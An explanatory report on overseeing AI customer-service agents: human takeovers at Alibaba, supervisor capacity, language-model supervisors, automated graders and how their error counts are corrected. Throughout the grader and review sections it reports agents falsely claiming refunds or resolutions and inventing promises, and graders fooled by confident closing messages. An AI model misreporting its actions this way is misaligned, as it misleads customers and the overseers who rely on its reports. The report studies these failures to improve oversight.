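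By then, on this account, workers saw little hope of saving the chat and put less effort into it. The researchers connect this with learned helplessness, the theory that people stop trying once they learn that their efforts make no difference. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages after an emotional alert, compared with 10.0 after a technical alert. A language model scored the messages, and those sent after emotional alerts also showed less initiative and fewer specific solutions, but just as much empathy.

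The drop in effort seems real but small, at about one message per chat. Replies took 21 seconds on average instead of 20, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper also reports that workers contributed only 43% of the exchanges in these chats, compared with 65% after technical alerts, but people who join a conversation later will contribute a smaller share however hard they work.

Slower replies don't necessarily mean that staff are making less effort, either. *Cognitive and Emotional Load Influence Response Time of Service Agents* (Rafaeli, Altman and Yom-Tov, 2019) studied 145,995 chats and found that staff took longer to reply when customers expressed more emotion. This may be because angry messages are harder to answer.

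Pay may have mattered too. Alibaba paid workers by the number of chats, and the paper mentions a bonus for quality only on chats unsuitable for the AI agent. If supervised chats had no such bonus, a worker who patiently won back an angry customer earned no more than one who got rid of her quickly.

The comparison between the four groups is also weaker evidence than the main experiment. Alibaba chose the workers at random, but which chats set off an alert, and when, was not random. The researchers could match chats only on how they began. A customer who becomes furious halfway through probably differs from the average customer who wrote a similar first message. Some would have become furious with a person too, for instance because the rules ruled out a refund, so late takeovers probably don't explain all of the damage in the emotional group. Supervisors may also have stepped into chats that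 they thought they could save.

Repeat contacts still give some support for stepping in early, since the difference between a 6-point rise and a 3-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The ratings are weaker evidence because customers rated only 17% of all chats in the study, which left 446 rated chats in the emotional comparison and 418 in the comparison for supervisors' own decisions. With so few, the difference between a fall of 0.93 and one of 0.52 could be due to chance. Angry customers may also have been more likely to leave a rating, as 23% of chats in the emotional comparison had one, against 15% to 17% in the other three comparisons.

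A company could find out whether earlier takeovers help by making its alerts more sensitive for a random half of chats. If they do help, that half should have fewer repeat contacts.

### Low ratings without an alert

Customers rated the 3,874 chats in which nobody stepped in 0.86 points lower than similar chats with a person, which is almost as bad as the result after an emotional alert. These chats otherwise looked successful because they were quick and set off no alert, and customers came back no more often than usual.

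This group lowered the AI agent's ratings more because it was much larger. Weighting each group's fall by its number of rated chats suggests that these conversations account for around 60% of the total drop, and those with emotional alerts for about a quarter. Quicker alerts for angry customers would therefore not address most of the drop.

Wang and colleagues suspect, plausibly, that the AI agent's way of communicating lowered its ratings, since the steady rate of repeat contacts gives no sign that it solved fewer problems. The low ratings are harder to excuse because the AI agent had easier customers. Its group excludes anyone the software detected getting frustrated or asking for something difficult, while the matched chats with people include some of both. For the same reason, the 48% saving in time is probably overstated.

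A customer can evidently be quite dissatisfied without writing anything that alert software recognises. But neither the low ratings nor the steady rate of repeat contacts shows how many answers were wrong.

The AI agent is more than two years old. A current one would probably need a person in fewer than 65% of its chats, and customers might prefer the way it writes. Alerts could still come late, because their timing depends on how soon the company's software detects that a customer is frustrated.

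### Specialised supervisors or a mixed job

Alibaba's supervisors spent most of their time on their own customers. Each supervised about 38 chats over the 17 days, two or three per working day, and handled dozens more alone.

This mixed job also seems to have helped with chats outside the AI agent's range, where ratings rose by 0.09 points. Workers switched away from these chats a little less often and spent about six seconds less on other things during each one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the AI agent had freed some of the workers' attention. This is surprising, because the AI agent finished only about one chat per worker per day without help. It would be wise to repeat the experiment before counting on this benefit.

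The alternative is to employ people who only supervise. Wang and colleagues expect that these supervisors would notice trouble sooner and step in more willingly. They would also spend all day with customers the AI agent had already annoyed, and might gradually forget how to solve the problems themselves. These guesses are reasonable, but the experiment couldn't test them because it included no specialised supervisors.

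Software suppliers tend to favour specialisation. Smart Customer Service's *Cresta Launches Agent Operations Center* describes a product that introduces a new job, the "AI Supervisor", for people who guide AI agents or join their conversations. In ASAPP's *The new job description in CX* (2025), the employee doesn't talk to the customer at all. When ASAPP's AI agent is unsure, it asks an employee to approve an exception or supply a missing fact, then carries on with the customer.

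ASAPP describes a scenario in which these advisers handle nearly three times as many cases an hour as ordinary staff, but calls it illustrative and says the underlying model is not predictive. The arrangement also relies on the AI agent to flag the cases where it needs help. If the agent invents a policy without flagging the case, an adviser who sees only the agent's questions will not see the invented policy.

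Rotating staff between watching conversations and serving customers might be a sensible compromise. Somebody would always be free to watch, and serving customers for part of the day would keep staff familiar with the prices and rules they need to recognise a wrong answer.

### How many chats one person can supervise

Mitchell and colleagues note that watching in real time can help people spot mistakes early, but that it often demands more than they can keep up with. A simple example shows how quickly this happens. (The numbers are invented.)

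Suppose an AI agent conducts 20 chats at once and each lasts 4 minutes, which makes 300 chats an hour. If 10% need a takeover and each takeover lasts 6 minutes, the supervisor has 30 × 6 = 180 minutes of work every hour. A supervisor who can handle three chats at once can do 3 × 60 = 180 minutes of work in that hour, so she has no time left to watch the other chats.

*FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising drones, uses a general formula for the number of machines one person can supervise. It divides the average time between the interventions each machine needs by the time one intervention takes. In the example, each of the 20 chat slots produces a takeover every 40 minutes, and each takeover lasts 6 minutes. A supervisor who handles one takeover at a time can therefore cover at most 40 ÷ 6, or 6.7, slots, while one who handles three at a time can cover 20.

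That limit assumes that takeovers arrive at regular intervals. In reality several customers may need help in the same minute. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling AI agents, uses a standard formula for queues:

average wait = chance of having to wait ÷ (takeovers staff can finish per hour − takeovers needed per hour)

The supervisor in the example can finish 30 takeovers an hour. The results below hold if takeovers arrive at random and vary in length as the formula assumes.

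| Takeovers needed per hour | Supervisors | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1 | 3 minutes |
| 27 | 1 | 16 minutes |
| 30 | 1 | Grows without limit |
| 30 | 2 | 12 seconds |

Even the 3-minute wait is nearly as long as a whole chat with the AI agent. Adding a second supervisor helps a lot and leaves the pair half their time for watching. *SARC* adds that it is too late for a person to step in once an action can't be undone. If nobody can respond in time, it has the software refuse the action.

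In the row with 21 takeovers, one supervisor is busy 70% of the time, which research on similar jobs suggests is about the maximum. *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task* (Lee, Kolling and Lewis, 2011) cites three earlier studies, on air traffic, missiles and drones, in which delays grew or performance fell at around that level. In the paper's own experiment, 28 students directed simulated aircraft, and errors rose steadily as the students got busier, with no sudden jump at 70%, so the figure is best used as a rule of thumb. In the example, it would limit one supervisor to 14 parallel chats instead of 20.

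Handling three chats at once, which was about normal at Alibaba, is also demanding. According to Wang and colleagues, *When More Is Less* (Goes, Ilk and colleagues, 2018), a study of chat staff at a large service company, found that such multitasking can slow replies and reduce quality.

The calculation depends heavily on the share of chats that need a person, which can vary with the type of customer. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test with simulated customers, AI agents transferred 3.8% of neutral customers to a human when the rules allowed it. They transferred 31.2% of one type of customer, who kept the conversation going after the agent gave its decision, and most of those transfers were wrong. In the invented example, takeovers would take about 68 minutes an hour at 3.8% and over 560 minutes at 31.2%, which would require more than three supervisors. At Alibaba's 65%, the company would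 need six or seven.

More sensitive alerts might bring people in earlier, but they would also add to supervisors' workload. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) presents a model in which sending more cases to a person can make a system less safe, because routine cases use up attention that the dangerous ones need. The result wasn't tested on real supervisors, but a company could check it by lowering the alert threshold and recording how long each alert waits.

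A company also has to count the work that comes after a chat. According to a model in *Queue & AI* (2026), AI relieves an overloaded team only if it reduces total staff time per case, including checking and rework. If 5% of the 300 chats in the example contained an error that took 20 minutes to correct, corrections would take 300 minutes for every hour of chats, compared with 180 minutes for takeovers. The supervisor's screen would not show any of this correction time.

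### Using a language model as the supervisor

Since people can watch only a few conversations properly, companies might have a second language model watch the rest. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this in the simulated back office of an online shop. In one task, AI agents had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, which meant finding the current policy among outdated ones, subtracting earlier refunds and not confusing two customers with similar names.

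The supervising model followed a recorded attempt step by step. Before every action that could not be undone, such as a refund, a cancellation or an email, it received the work so far and the proposed action. It could let the AI agent proceed or, at most once per task, replace the action with another. Of 87 attempts, 62 would have failed without intervention and 25 would have succeeded, and the supervising model was not told which were which.

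To measure the effect of the replacement action, Canale and Soulis reset the simulated shop to the moment before the original action, inserted the replacement and let the same AI agent finish the task five times. They then did the same with the original action and subtracted that success rate from the first, so that they didn't credit the supervising model with tasks the agent would have completed anyway.

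| Supervising model | Stepped in on failing attempts | Rise in their success rate | False alarms on successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 46 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 44 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 36 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 33 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 31 points | 3 of 25 |

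All five models stepped in on nearly every failing attempt, but even the best rescued fewer than half of them. The models were evidently much better at noticing a problem than at choosing the one action that would fix it. This suggests using such a model to call in a person, who can do more than replace a single action.

GPT-6.1 Sol had particular trouble with timing. Its corrections raised the success rate by 31 points when it watched live, and by 45 points when Canale and Soulis showed it the complete failed attempts and told it that they had failed. When it watched live, it often stepped in early and made the AI agent read another document or order, but the agent then continued by itself and could still make the same mistake. Stepping in early helps less when the supervisor hands the work straight back, whereas a person who takes over a chat stays until the end.

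Small models did surprisingly well. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, was one of the two best supervisors, although it had produced 41 of the 62 failing attempts. It had worked on the tasks without extended reasoning, but reasoned at length as a supervisor. So a company might be able to check its AI agent with a model that is no more powerful but reasons for longer. The extra reasoning would slow down a live chat, because each attempt contained an average of 17 actions to check.

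False alarms were fairly rare and did almost no harm in the test, mostly because the replacement was a refund or email much like the one the AI agent was about to issue. They would matter more in a real service, where most cases go well. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 cases are heading for failure, and that a supervising model catches all of them but also raises a false alarm on 12% of the rest, as two of the five models tested did. It would stop 164 cases, of which 114, or 70%, would have been fine. If each alarm went to a person, most of that person's checks would be unnecessary.

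The test included no live customers, and Canale and Soulis chose failures that the AI agents repeated, so the gains may not carry over to a chat service. The method's important advantage over Alibaba's alerts is that it compares the AI agent's next action with the shop's policies and records, so it can stop a wrong refund even when the customer is happy. But it checks only before an action, and in a chat almost every reply is an action that the company can't take back. It would probably also approve an answer from an outdated policy page, since it reads the same page as the AI agent.

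## Reviewing finished conversations

A reviewer reading a finished conversation can look up whether a refund went out. A supervisor rarely has time to do that while other chats are waiting. By the time of the review, though, the customer may already have relied on a wrong answer.

### Checking one conversation

A thorough review takes four steps.

1. Draw the conversation from the full list of those the AI agent handled, including the ones customers abandoned, and not just from complaints.
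2. Compare each factual claim and each promised action with the system record and with the policy in force that day.
3. Grade the conversation against each rule that applied to it.
4. Record what caused any error.

Suppose a customer tells the lamp shop on 12 March that a $40 lamp arrived cracked. The AI agent replies: "I'm sorry about that! I can see your order, and you don't need to send the lamp back. Your refund of $40 has been issued and should reach your card within five days." The customer writes back, "Great, thank you."

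Anyone who reads only this text will pass it. Checking each claim gives a different result.

| Claim | Where the reviewer looks | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| "I can see your order" | Log of lookups | True: the AI agent found the order |
| "You don't need to send the lamp back" | Returns policy of 12 March | True for damaged items under $50 |
| "Your refund of $40 has been issued" | Payment system | False: the request timed out and no refund exists |
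| "Within five days" | Refund policy of 12 March | True of refunds in general, but there is no refund |

Nothing in the wording separates the false claim from the true ones, so the reviewer has to check them all.

The reviewer also needs the version of the policy that applied at the time of the conversation. If the shop changed its rules on 20 March and she checks an earlier conversation against the new ones, she may mark correct answers as wrong. The shop therefore has to keep dated copies of its old policies.

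*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) instructs an automated grader to judge the AI agent only on information the agent could see. That is fair to the agent, but an answer copied from an outdated page would pass. It is better to record separately whether the customer got a correct answer and whether the agent properly used the information it had.

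A single mark out of ten is little help to whoever has to fix the problem. Yu and colleagues used an automated grader that had to give, for each rule, a pass or fail, a severity (critical, major or minor) and a reference to the event in the log that supported the verdict. Human reviewers could record the same three things, so that a colleague can check each verdict against the event cited.

*When Errors Become Narratives* offers a useful template for describing the cause of a failure, drawn from a personal-assistant system. It separates the *trigger* that started the failure from the *amplifier* that let it spread and the *concealer* that hid it. In the lamp case, the trigger was the timeout. The amplifier might be an instruction that let the AI agent confirm a refund before the payment system reported success, and the concealer might be a rule that marks a case as solved when the customer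 says "thank you". The paper also recommends recording who noticed the failure and how long it had gone unnoticed. In that system, this ranged from 13 hours to 60 days.

### How many conversations to read

Contact centres have traditionally reviewed very few of their conversations. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) and McKinsey's *AI mastery in customer care* both put the share at typically less than 5% of calls. Jacobs (2026), in *Too Much, Too Little, Too Late*, remembers a "land of 2 percent", when reviewers checked a handful of random calls per employee each month. All three figures are low, but they look like industry rules of thumb rather than survey results.

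The share matters less than the number. If a proportion *p* of conversations contain an error and a reviewer reads *n* of them at random, then:

chance of seeing at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| True error rate | Conversations read | Chance of seeing at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 | 63% |
| 0.5% | 598 | 95% |
| 0.05% (1 in 2,000) | 200 | 9.5% |
| 0.05% (1 in 2,000) | 5,990 | 95% |

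A clean sample is easy to overrate. If the reviewer finds no errors in 200 conversations, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, because at that rate one such sample in 20 would contain no errors. An AI agent with 10,000 conversations a week could then be giving 150 customers a wrong answer. (A quick way to get this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of conversations read.)

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) reports that reviewers got through only 10 to 15 cases in a six-hour day. At that pace, 200 conversations would take one person 13 to 20 days, and 598 would take 40 to 60. The reviewers also compared each phone conversation with a text version and an ideal version, so a simpler check should go faster.

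The formula assumes that the reviewer catches every error she reads, which is too optimistic. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people separately checked 80 test conversations with an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. One flagged 15 conversations and the other nine. In seven of the eight conversations they disagreed on, one of them had missed a real defect, so the second person had found at most nine of about 15. If 0.5% of conversations contain an error, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors has only a 45% chance of finding at least one by reading 200 conversations, and needs to read 997 for a 95% chance.

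### Random samples and risky cases

A random sample gives a fair estimate of how often the AI agent is wrong, but it is a slow way to find errors. Suppose, in an invented example, that 200 of 10,000 conversations contain an error. The company flags 1,000 conversations as risky because they involve a refund, a recently changed policy, a disputed fact or a customer who came back. If half of the errors are in this group, 10% of the flagged conversations contain an error, compared with about 2% of a random sample.

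| How the company picks 200 conversations | Errors it can expect to find |
|---|---|
| All at random | 4 |
| All from the risky group | 20 |
| 100 from the risky group, 100 from the rest | 11 |

Reading only risky cases finds the most errors, but staff can't tell much about the whole service from the 10% error rate among those cases. They also miss the other 100 errors, which are in conversations nobody reads. The company based its risk categories on problems it already knew about, and it may be wrong about where the others are.

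If the company reviews 100 conversations from each group, it can both find errors and estimate the overall error rate, as long as it weights the results by each group's share of all conversations. It would find errors in about 10% of the risky conversations and 1.1% of the rest, and 10% × 0.1 + 1.1% × 0.9 gives the true rate of about 2%. Dividing the 11 errors by the 200 conversations reviewed would give 5.5%.

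Sampling by risk is most useful for finding errors that affect few customers. If an error occurs in five of 10,000 conversations, a random sample of 200 will probably miss all five. But if all five errors concern a return rule that changed that week, and only 60 customers asked about that rule, a reviewer can read all 60 conversations.

Repeat contacts are harder to use this way. A company with as many as Wang and colleagues found at Alibaba could read only some of them, and it would have to wait a week to identify them. It could sensibly select the random sample and the refund conversations straight away, then return a week later for conversations whose customers had contacted it again.

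### What an automated grader can see

An automated grader can read all 10,000 conversations, ideally alongside the log and the policies. The checklist in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors* covers the lamp problem by requiring the grader to raise a flag if the AI agent claimed to have done something without an earlier successful request to the system.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a simulated refund desk to test what such graders notice. The test set contained 100 correct cases and 300 with one planted fault each. In 200 of the faulty cases, the final reply was the same as in the correct version. For example, the AI agent paid a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible.

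A language-model grader that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these hidden faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct cases just as often, so it could not tell the two apart. When Mohammadi gave the same model the full log and told it to check each step, it flagged all 200 faulty cases and none of the 100 correct ones.

A company therefore has to test a grader on good conversations as well as bad ones. A smaller model in the same study caught 99% of the faults, but only by flagging 397 of the 400 cases.

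Even the successful grader was poor at checking the reply itself. Mohammadi added an invented promise to 50 replies, and the grader caught nine, eight of which contained the same sentence about a voucher. It passed a reply that ended "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no subscription appeared anywhere in the log. The study tested only four invented sentences and used small models well behind today's best, so a current grader might do much better.

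Planted faults may also be too easy to catch. When a language model ran the refund desk itself, it made detectable errors in 13 of 60 cases, and the step-by-step grader flagged only six of them. In the other seven, the AI agent looked up the order, stopped, and replied as if it had resolved the case.

Advani found the same weakness in larger models that graded simulated airline, retail and telecom conversations. Each grader's score was how often it rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best of the five graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.64, and giving it the full task specification didn't help. The graders tended to accept confident closing messages as true. Sonnet scored 0.58 when it read the whole conversation and did better when Advani removed the closing message. All five models are now more than a year old.

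A simple program that learned which words tend to accompany false successes scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, compared with 0.64 for the best grader. Those scores are better evidence that the program was ahead than Advani's other comparison, in which each method flagged 10% of conversations and the program found 72% of false successes while the best grader found 13%. The second comparison puts the grader at a disadvantage because false successes made up about 7% of the conversations in the program's test but nearly half of those in the grader's. Even a perfect grader could have found only about a fifth of them by flagging 10%.

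Half of the conversations the program flagged at that level were fine, and it would need 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind to work in a new business.

One remedy is to check the agent's actions without letting the grader see its polite text. *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, uses ordinary code to check the log, one language model to judge what code can't, and a second model, which reads only the transcript, to judge how the call went. According to the paper, when one grader does everything, a fluent transcript starts to influence the grader's verdict on the actions.

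An even simpler check is possible for refunds and support tickets. Code can find every conversation in which the AI agent says it has issued a refund and look for a matching payment. This would catch the lamp error, and the only language judgement needed is recognising the agent's claim.

### Checklists and alarms that miss the problem

Zhang and colleagues compared a coffee brand's existing automatic pass-or-fail check on its ordering agent with a full human review. In one batch of test conversations, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the check had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the check had marked none of the conversations as failing.

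The grader wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described trouble with the shopping cart or with confirming an order. But its checklist had headings only for understanding the customer, keeping to the brand's tone and personalising the service, and the grader filed 113 of the 114 notes under tone.

The notes had no effect because the pass-or-fail check didn't use the grader's scores. The result depended only on crashes and a few fixed tests. In one test, a customer said she had just realised she was allergic to dairy and told the AI agent to confirm the order anyway. The grader had no heading for safety, so it filed this case under tone too.

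The customers were simulated and many of the situations were deliberately difficult, so a live service would probably have fewer such defects. But the design mistakes are easy to repeat. A checklist needs headings for what the AI agent did, such as payments, confirmations and transfers, and a serious finding under any heading has to reach a person.

A broken check can also make a service look free of errors. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes a personal-assistant system in which 67 automated checks ran for months without testing anything. The author's solution was to break the system on purpose and see whether each check responded. A company can test its grader the same way, by adding a few conversations with known errors to the queue every week.

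### How well graders agree with people

Singh and colleagues had people, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 score the same 242 retail and telecom conversations. The average human score for whether the AI agent wasted the customer's time with extra turns was 76% to 97% of the models' scores. Safety scores differed much more, and in telecom the human scores were three to six times as high as the models'. The researchers interpret this as people recording many more safety events. The models also gave much higher scores for whether customers achieved their goal after the system had misheard them.

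These comparisons use averages, and the human reviewers also disagreed with each other. In one set of retail conversations, three reviewers gave average scores of 0.20, 0.26 and 0.65 for reaching the goal. A company therefore has to agree on what counts as success before it can judge whether the grader is wrong.

Similar averages can also hide disagreement about individual answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes an assistant that answers students' questions about policy. People and a GPT-5.4 grader scored its answers from 0 to 2. Their average scores for whether the retrieved text supported the answer were almost the same, at 1.63 and 1.67. Yet their agreement on individual answers, measured by kappa, was only 0.40, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed even less on whether the answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.14, and the grader scored correctness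 higher than people did.

The most favourable result comes from a narrower task. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), a GPT-4o grader and human annotators checked summaries of 522 support cases, and an expert auditor supplied the right answers. The grader beat the annotators on almost every measure and was about 15 times faster, but it only had to compare two texts it was given. Checking a refund also requires the payment record, and a grader can't make up for a missing record by reading more carefully.

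A company should measure a language model's agreement with human reviewers separately for each item on the checklist. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) cites a study of empathetic communication in which agreement between experts and a model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities. The paper argues that even high agreement is a poor reason to stop using human reviewers, because the model may be rating something slightly different. It recommends using the model's scores as a cheap supplement to human ratings.

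Graders can be influenced by irrelevant details as well. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, who work for the software vendor Observe.AI, had 18 language models grade 3,000 real transcripts of human staff. They then changed details that shouldn't affect the grade, such as the employee's name or how formal the wording was. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13% of the yes-or-no verdicts changed. Information about past performance had the largest effect, changing up to 16.4% of verdicts. A company that grades its AI agent this way should therefore not tell the grader how well the agent did last month.

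### Correcting the grader's count

Suppose that 2% of 10,000 conversations are wrong, and that a grader catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the good ones. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Good | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The grader flags 650 conversations, but only 160 of them, about a quarter, contain a real error. A manager who took the 6.5% flag rate as the error rate would think the AI agent makes errors more than three times as often as it does, and would still not know about the 40 errors the grader missed.

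If the company knows how often the grader is wrong in each direction, it can work back to the true rate. The grader's *sensitivity* is the share of wrong conversations it flags (0.80), and its *specificity* is the share of good ones it leaves alone (0.95). The share it flags is then:

share flagged = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

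true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 ÷ 0.75, or 2%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for automated graders, with a margin of error that includes uncertainty about the grader itself. That uncertainty matters when errors are rare, because the result then depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. If the grader flags 4% of good conversations rather than 5%, the same 650 flags imply an error rate of 3.3%, and if it flags 6%, they imply 0.7%.

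If people have checked the grader's verdicts on 200 wrong and 200 good conversations, the formula of Lee and colleagues gives the 2% estimate a margin of about 4 percentage points either way, which makes it nearly useless. If the reviewers had instead read 400 random conversations without the grader, the margin would have been about 1.4 points. Lee and colleagues note that their method beats human review alone only under some conditions, which evidently do not include a rare error combined with a fairly common false alarm.

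The correction fails if the grader flags nothing, as Zhang and colleagues note about the ordering agent's check. With the specificity and sensitivity above, no flags would give an impossible error rate of −6.7%.

The correction can also go wrong when the company changes its AI agent. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, focuses on the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. The closer it is to 0, the more it magnifies any error in the numerator. When one grader marked two language models' answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.53 for one model and 0.18 for the other. Fiedler shows that using the same correction for two models can make the worse one look better. A company that moves its AI agent to a new language model should therefore measure the grader's sensitivity and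 specificity again before comparing old and new error rates.

### Finding what the grader missed

Staff can measure the grader's sensitivity only by reading conversations it did not flag. In the example, the grader missed 40 errors among 9,350 unflagged conversations, or about 1 in 234. A reviewer who reads 200 of these conversations has a 42% chance of finding no errors, and might conclude that the grader catches everything. If she finds two, she will estimate that it catches only 63% of errors.

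If she reads 2,350 conversations, she can expect to find about ten errors the grader missed. That would put the grader's sensitivity between roughly 70% and 90%, which is still imprecise but enough to decide whether the grader is worth using.

This reading can also make the correction formula unnecessary. If reviewers check all 650 flagged conversations too, they know how many flags are real and have a fair estimate of the misses, so they can simply add the two numbers.

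| How reviewers spend 3,000 readings | Errors found | Margin on the 2% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 at random | about 60 | ±0.4 points |
| All 650 flagged and 2,350 of the rest | about 170 | ±0.2 points |

An imperfect grader can still be very useful for deciding which conversations people read, even when its count is misleading. Few companies could afford 3,000 careful reviews a week, but they can collect the sample of unflagged conversations over several months if neither the AI agent nor the grader changes during that time.

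### How to show a reviewer what the AI agent did

Logs can be long and tedious to read, so a company may want to give reviewers a summary instead. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of displaying an AI agent's work in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent browsed the web for its user, so the results may not apply exactly to customer service.

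In the opening study, participants used an ordinary display that listed the agent's steps, with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 finished attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it, and only three of those participants noticed. Another participant ordered a pizza and two side dishes, and believed the display when it listed three items in the cart, although there were only two. As in the lamp problem, the participant had read the agent's account of its actions instead of looking at the result.

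The researchers then compared three kinds of summary for finished tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants noticed 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of what a correct answer required. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. Each summary was tested on different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. The checklist also took the longest to use.

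For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full list of steps and added the assumptions the AI agent had made. Participants who correctly spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old, too small a difference to mean much with 12 people. But when participants wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

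The ticks on the checklist may have contributed to the problem. The researchers based them on the AI agent's account, so any requirement the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. A tick beside "refund issued" on a reviewer's screen should come from the payment system instead.

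## How frontline staff find an error and correct it for everyone affected

A reviewer sees a conversation and the records behind it, but seldom learns what happened to the customer afterwards. Frontline staff hear about it because some customers the AI agent misinformed come back.

### What customers bring back

When the customer with the broken lamp writes to ask about her missing $40, the employee who answers learns of the error from one sentence. A reviewer could have found it only by picking that chat out of thousands and checking the payment system.

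Other customers quote a promise the assistant made. If one of them writes "your assistant told me returns were free", an employee who handles returns every day knows that the shop charges $6, even if an old help page lists them as free.

Some customers ask about a ticket or a promised phone call, and the employee finds no record of it. A case that nobody created can't appear on a list of overdue cases. Unless the company checks the AI agent's claims against its tickets, it may learn of the problem only when the customer loses patience.

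Staff have some reason to doubt a customer's account of what the AI agent said, because customers misremember and a few lie. But an employee who can open the transcript can check the account without waiting for a screenshot like the one Jake Moffatt sent Air Canada.

Customers rarely complain about errors that they believe or benefit from, so staff reports can show that an error exists but not how common it is.

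### Five steps at a hand-over

Suppose the lamp customer reaches an employee on 26 March, and all she asks is where her refund is. (The details are invented.)

1. **Read the transcript.** The employee reads the whole conversation, not just the AI agent's summary.
2. **Check each promise against the system record.** The payment system shows no refund. The AI agent had also promised to cancel the customer's monthly order of light bulbs, which she hasn't mentioned. That order is still active, and the next payment is due in four days.
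3. **Settle the customer's case.** The employee issues the refund, cancels the bulbs and waits for both systems to confirm. She also tells the customer plainly that the earlier message was wrong, since otherwise the customer has two conflicting answers from the same shop.
4. **Tag the suspected cause.** A short list is enough: wrong or outdated document, missing customer data, failed action, misread rule, invented answer, unknown. Without "unknown", staff who aren't sure will pick something at random.
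5. **Report it.** The report needs a link to the conversation, the false sentence copied word for word, and the correct fact.

The tag and the report don't help the customer who is waiting, so a busy employee will probably skip them first. If the company pays her per chat, as Alibaba did, she also loses money by writing a report.

A pilot at Airbnb suggests that the extra work can be manageable. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how 40 support employees used a tool that drafted replies for them. While handling more than 5,000 cases, they marked which help documents were irrelevant and which information was missing. Each of them did this for about 11 cases a day and got through about as much work as colleagues who didn't. However, they had hours to answer each message, and staff in a live chat have much less time.

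The pilot results are also a reason to report at once. In a comparison of about 2,000 cases, some staff flagged missing information while still dealing with the customer, and others did it afterwards. Human experts and a language model checked whether the flags fitted what the employee had told the customer. They agreed with 76.5% of the immediate flags and 63.9% of the later ones, perhaps because people soon forget which rule or record they relied on. For the other kinds of feedback, such as which draft was better, the delay made little difference.

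### Why single reports are not enough

Suppose the lamp shop begins charging $6 for returns on 1 May, but an old help page still lists them as free. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Over the next 40 days, the AI agent gives the old answer to 168 customers, or about four a day. If 5% of them complain, the shop gets about eight complaints, or one every five days.

The shop has 30 employees, and the eight complaints reach eight different people. Each of those people meets one annoyed customer, refunds $6 as a courtesy and thinks no more about it. Nobody sees two. (If chance decides who takes each complaint, somebody will get two about 64% of the time, but there is only about a 5% chance that anyone gets three.)

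Now suppose that staff send their reports to a shared list, and that somebody investigates whenever three reports concern the same rule.

| Who reports | Reports in 40 days | Third report arrives | Customers misled by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff who get a complaint | 8 | Day 15 | 63 |
| Half of them | 4 | Day 30 | 126 |
| Nobody | 0 | Never | 168 and rising |

The real delay would be longer, because customers don't discover the charge until they return something. But the table shows that if half the staff don't report the error, it reaches twice as many people before anyone investigates.

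Someone also has to recognise that the reports describe the same error. One employee may write "postage", another "return fee" and a third "customer upset about $6". The tag "outdated document" is too broad to group them by, since it could cover dozens of unrelated pages. Grouping reports by the rule in question works better, so each one should include the false sentence and the correct fact.

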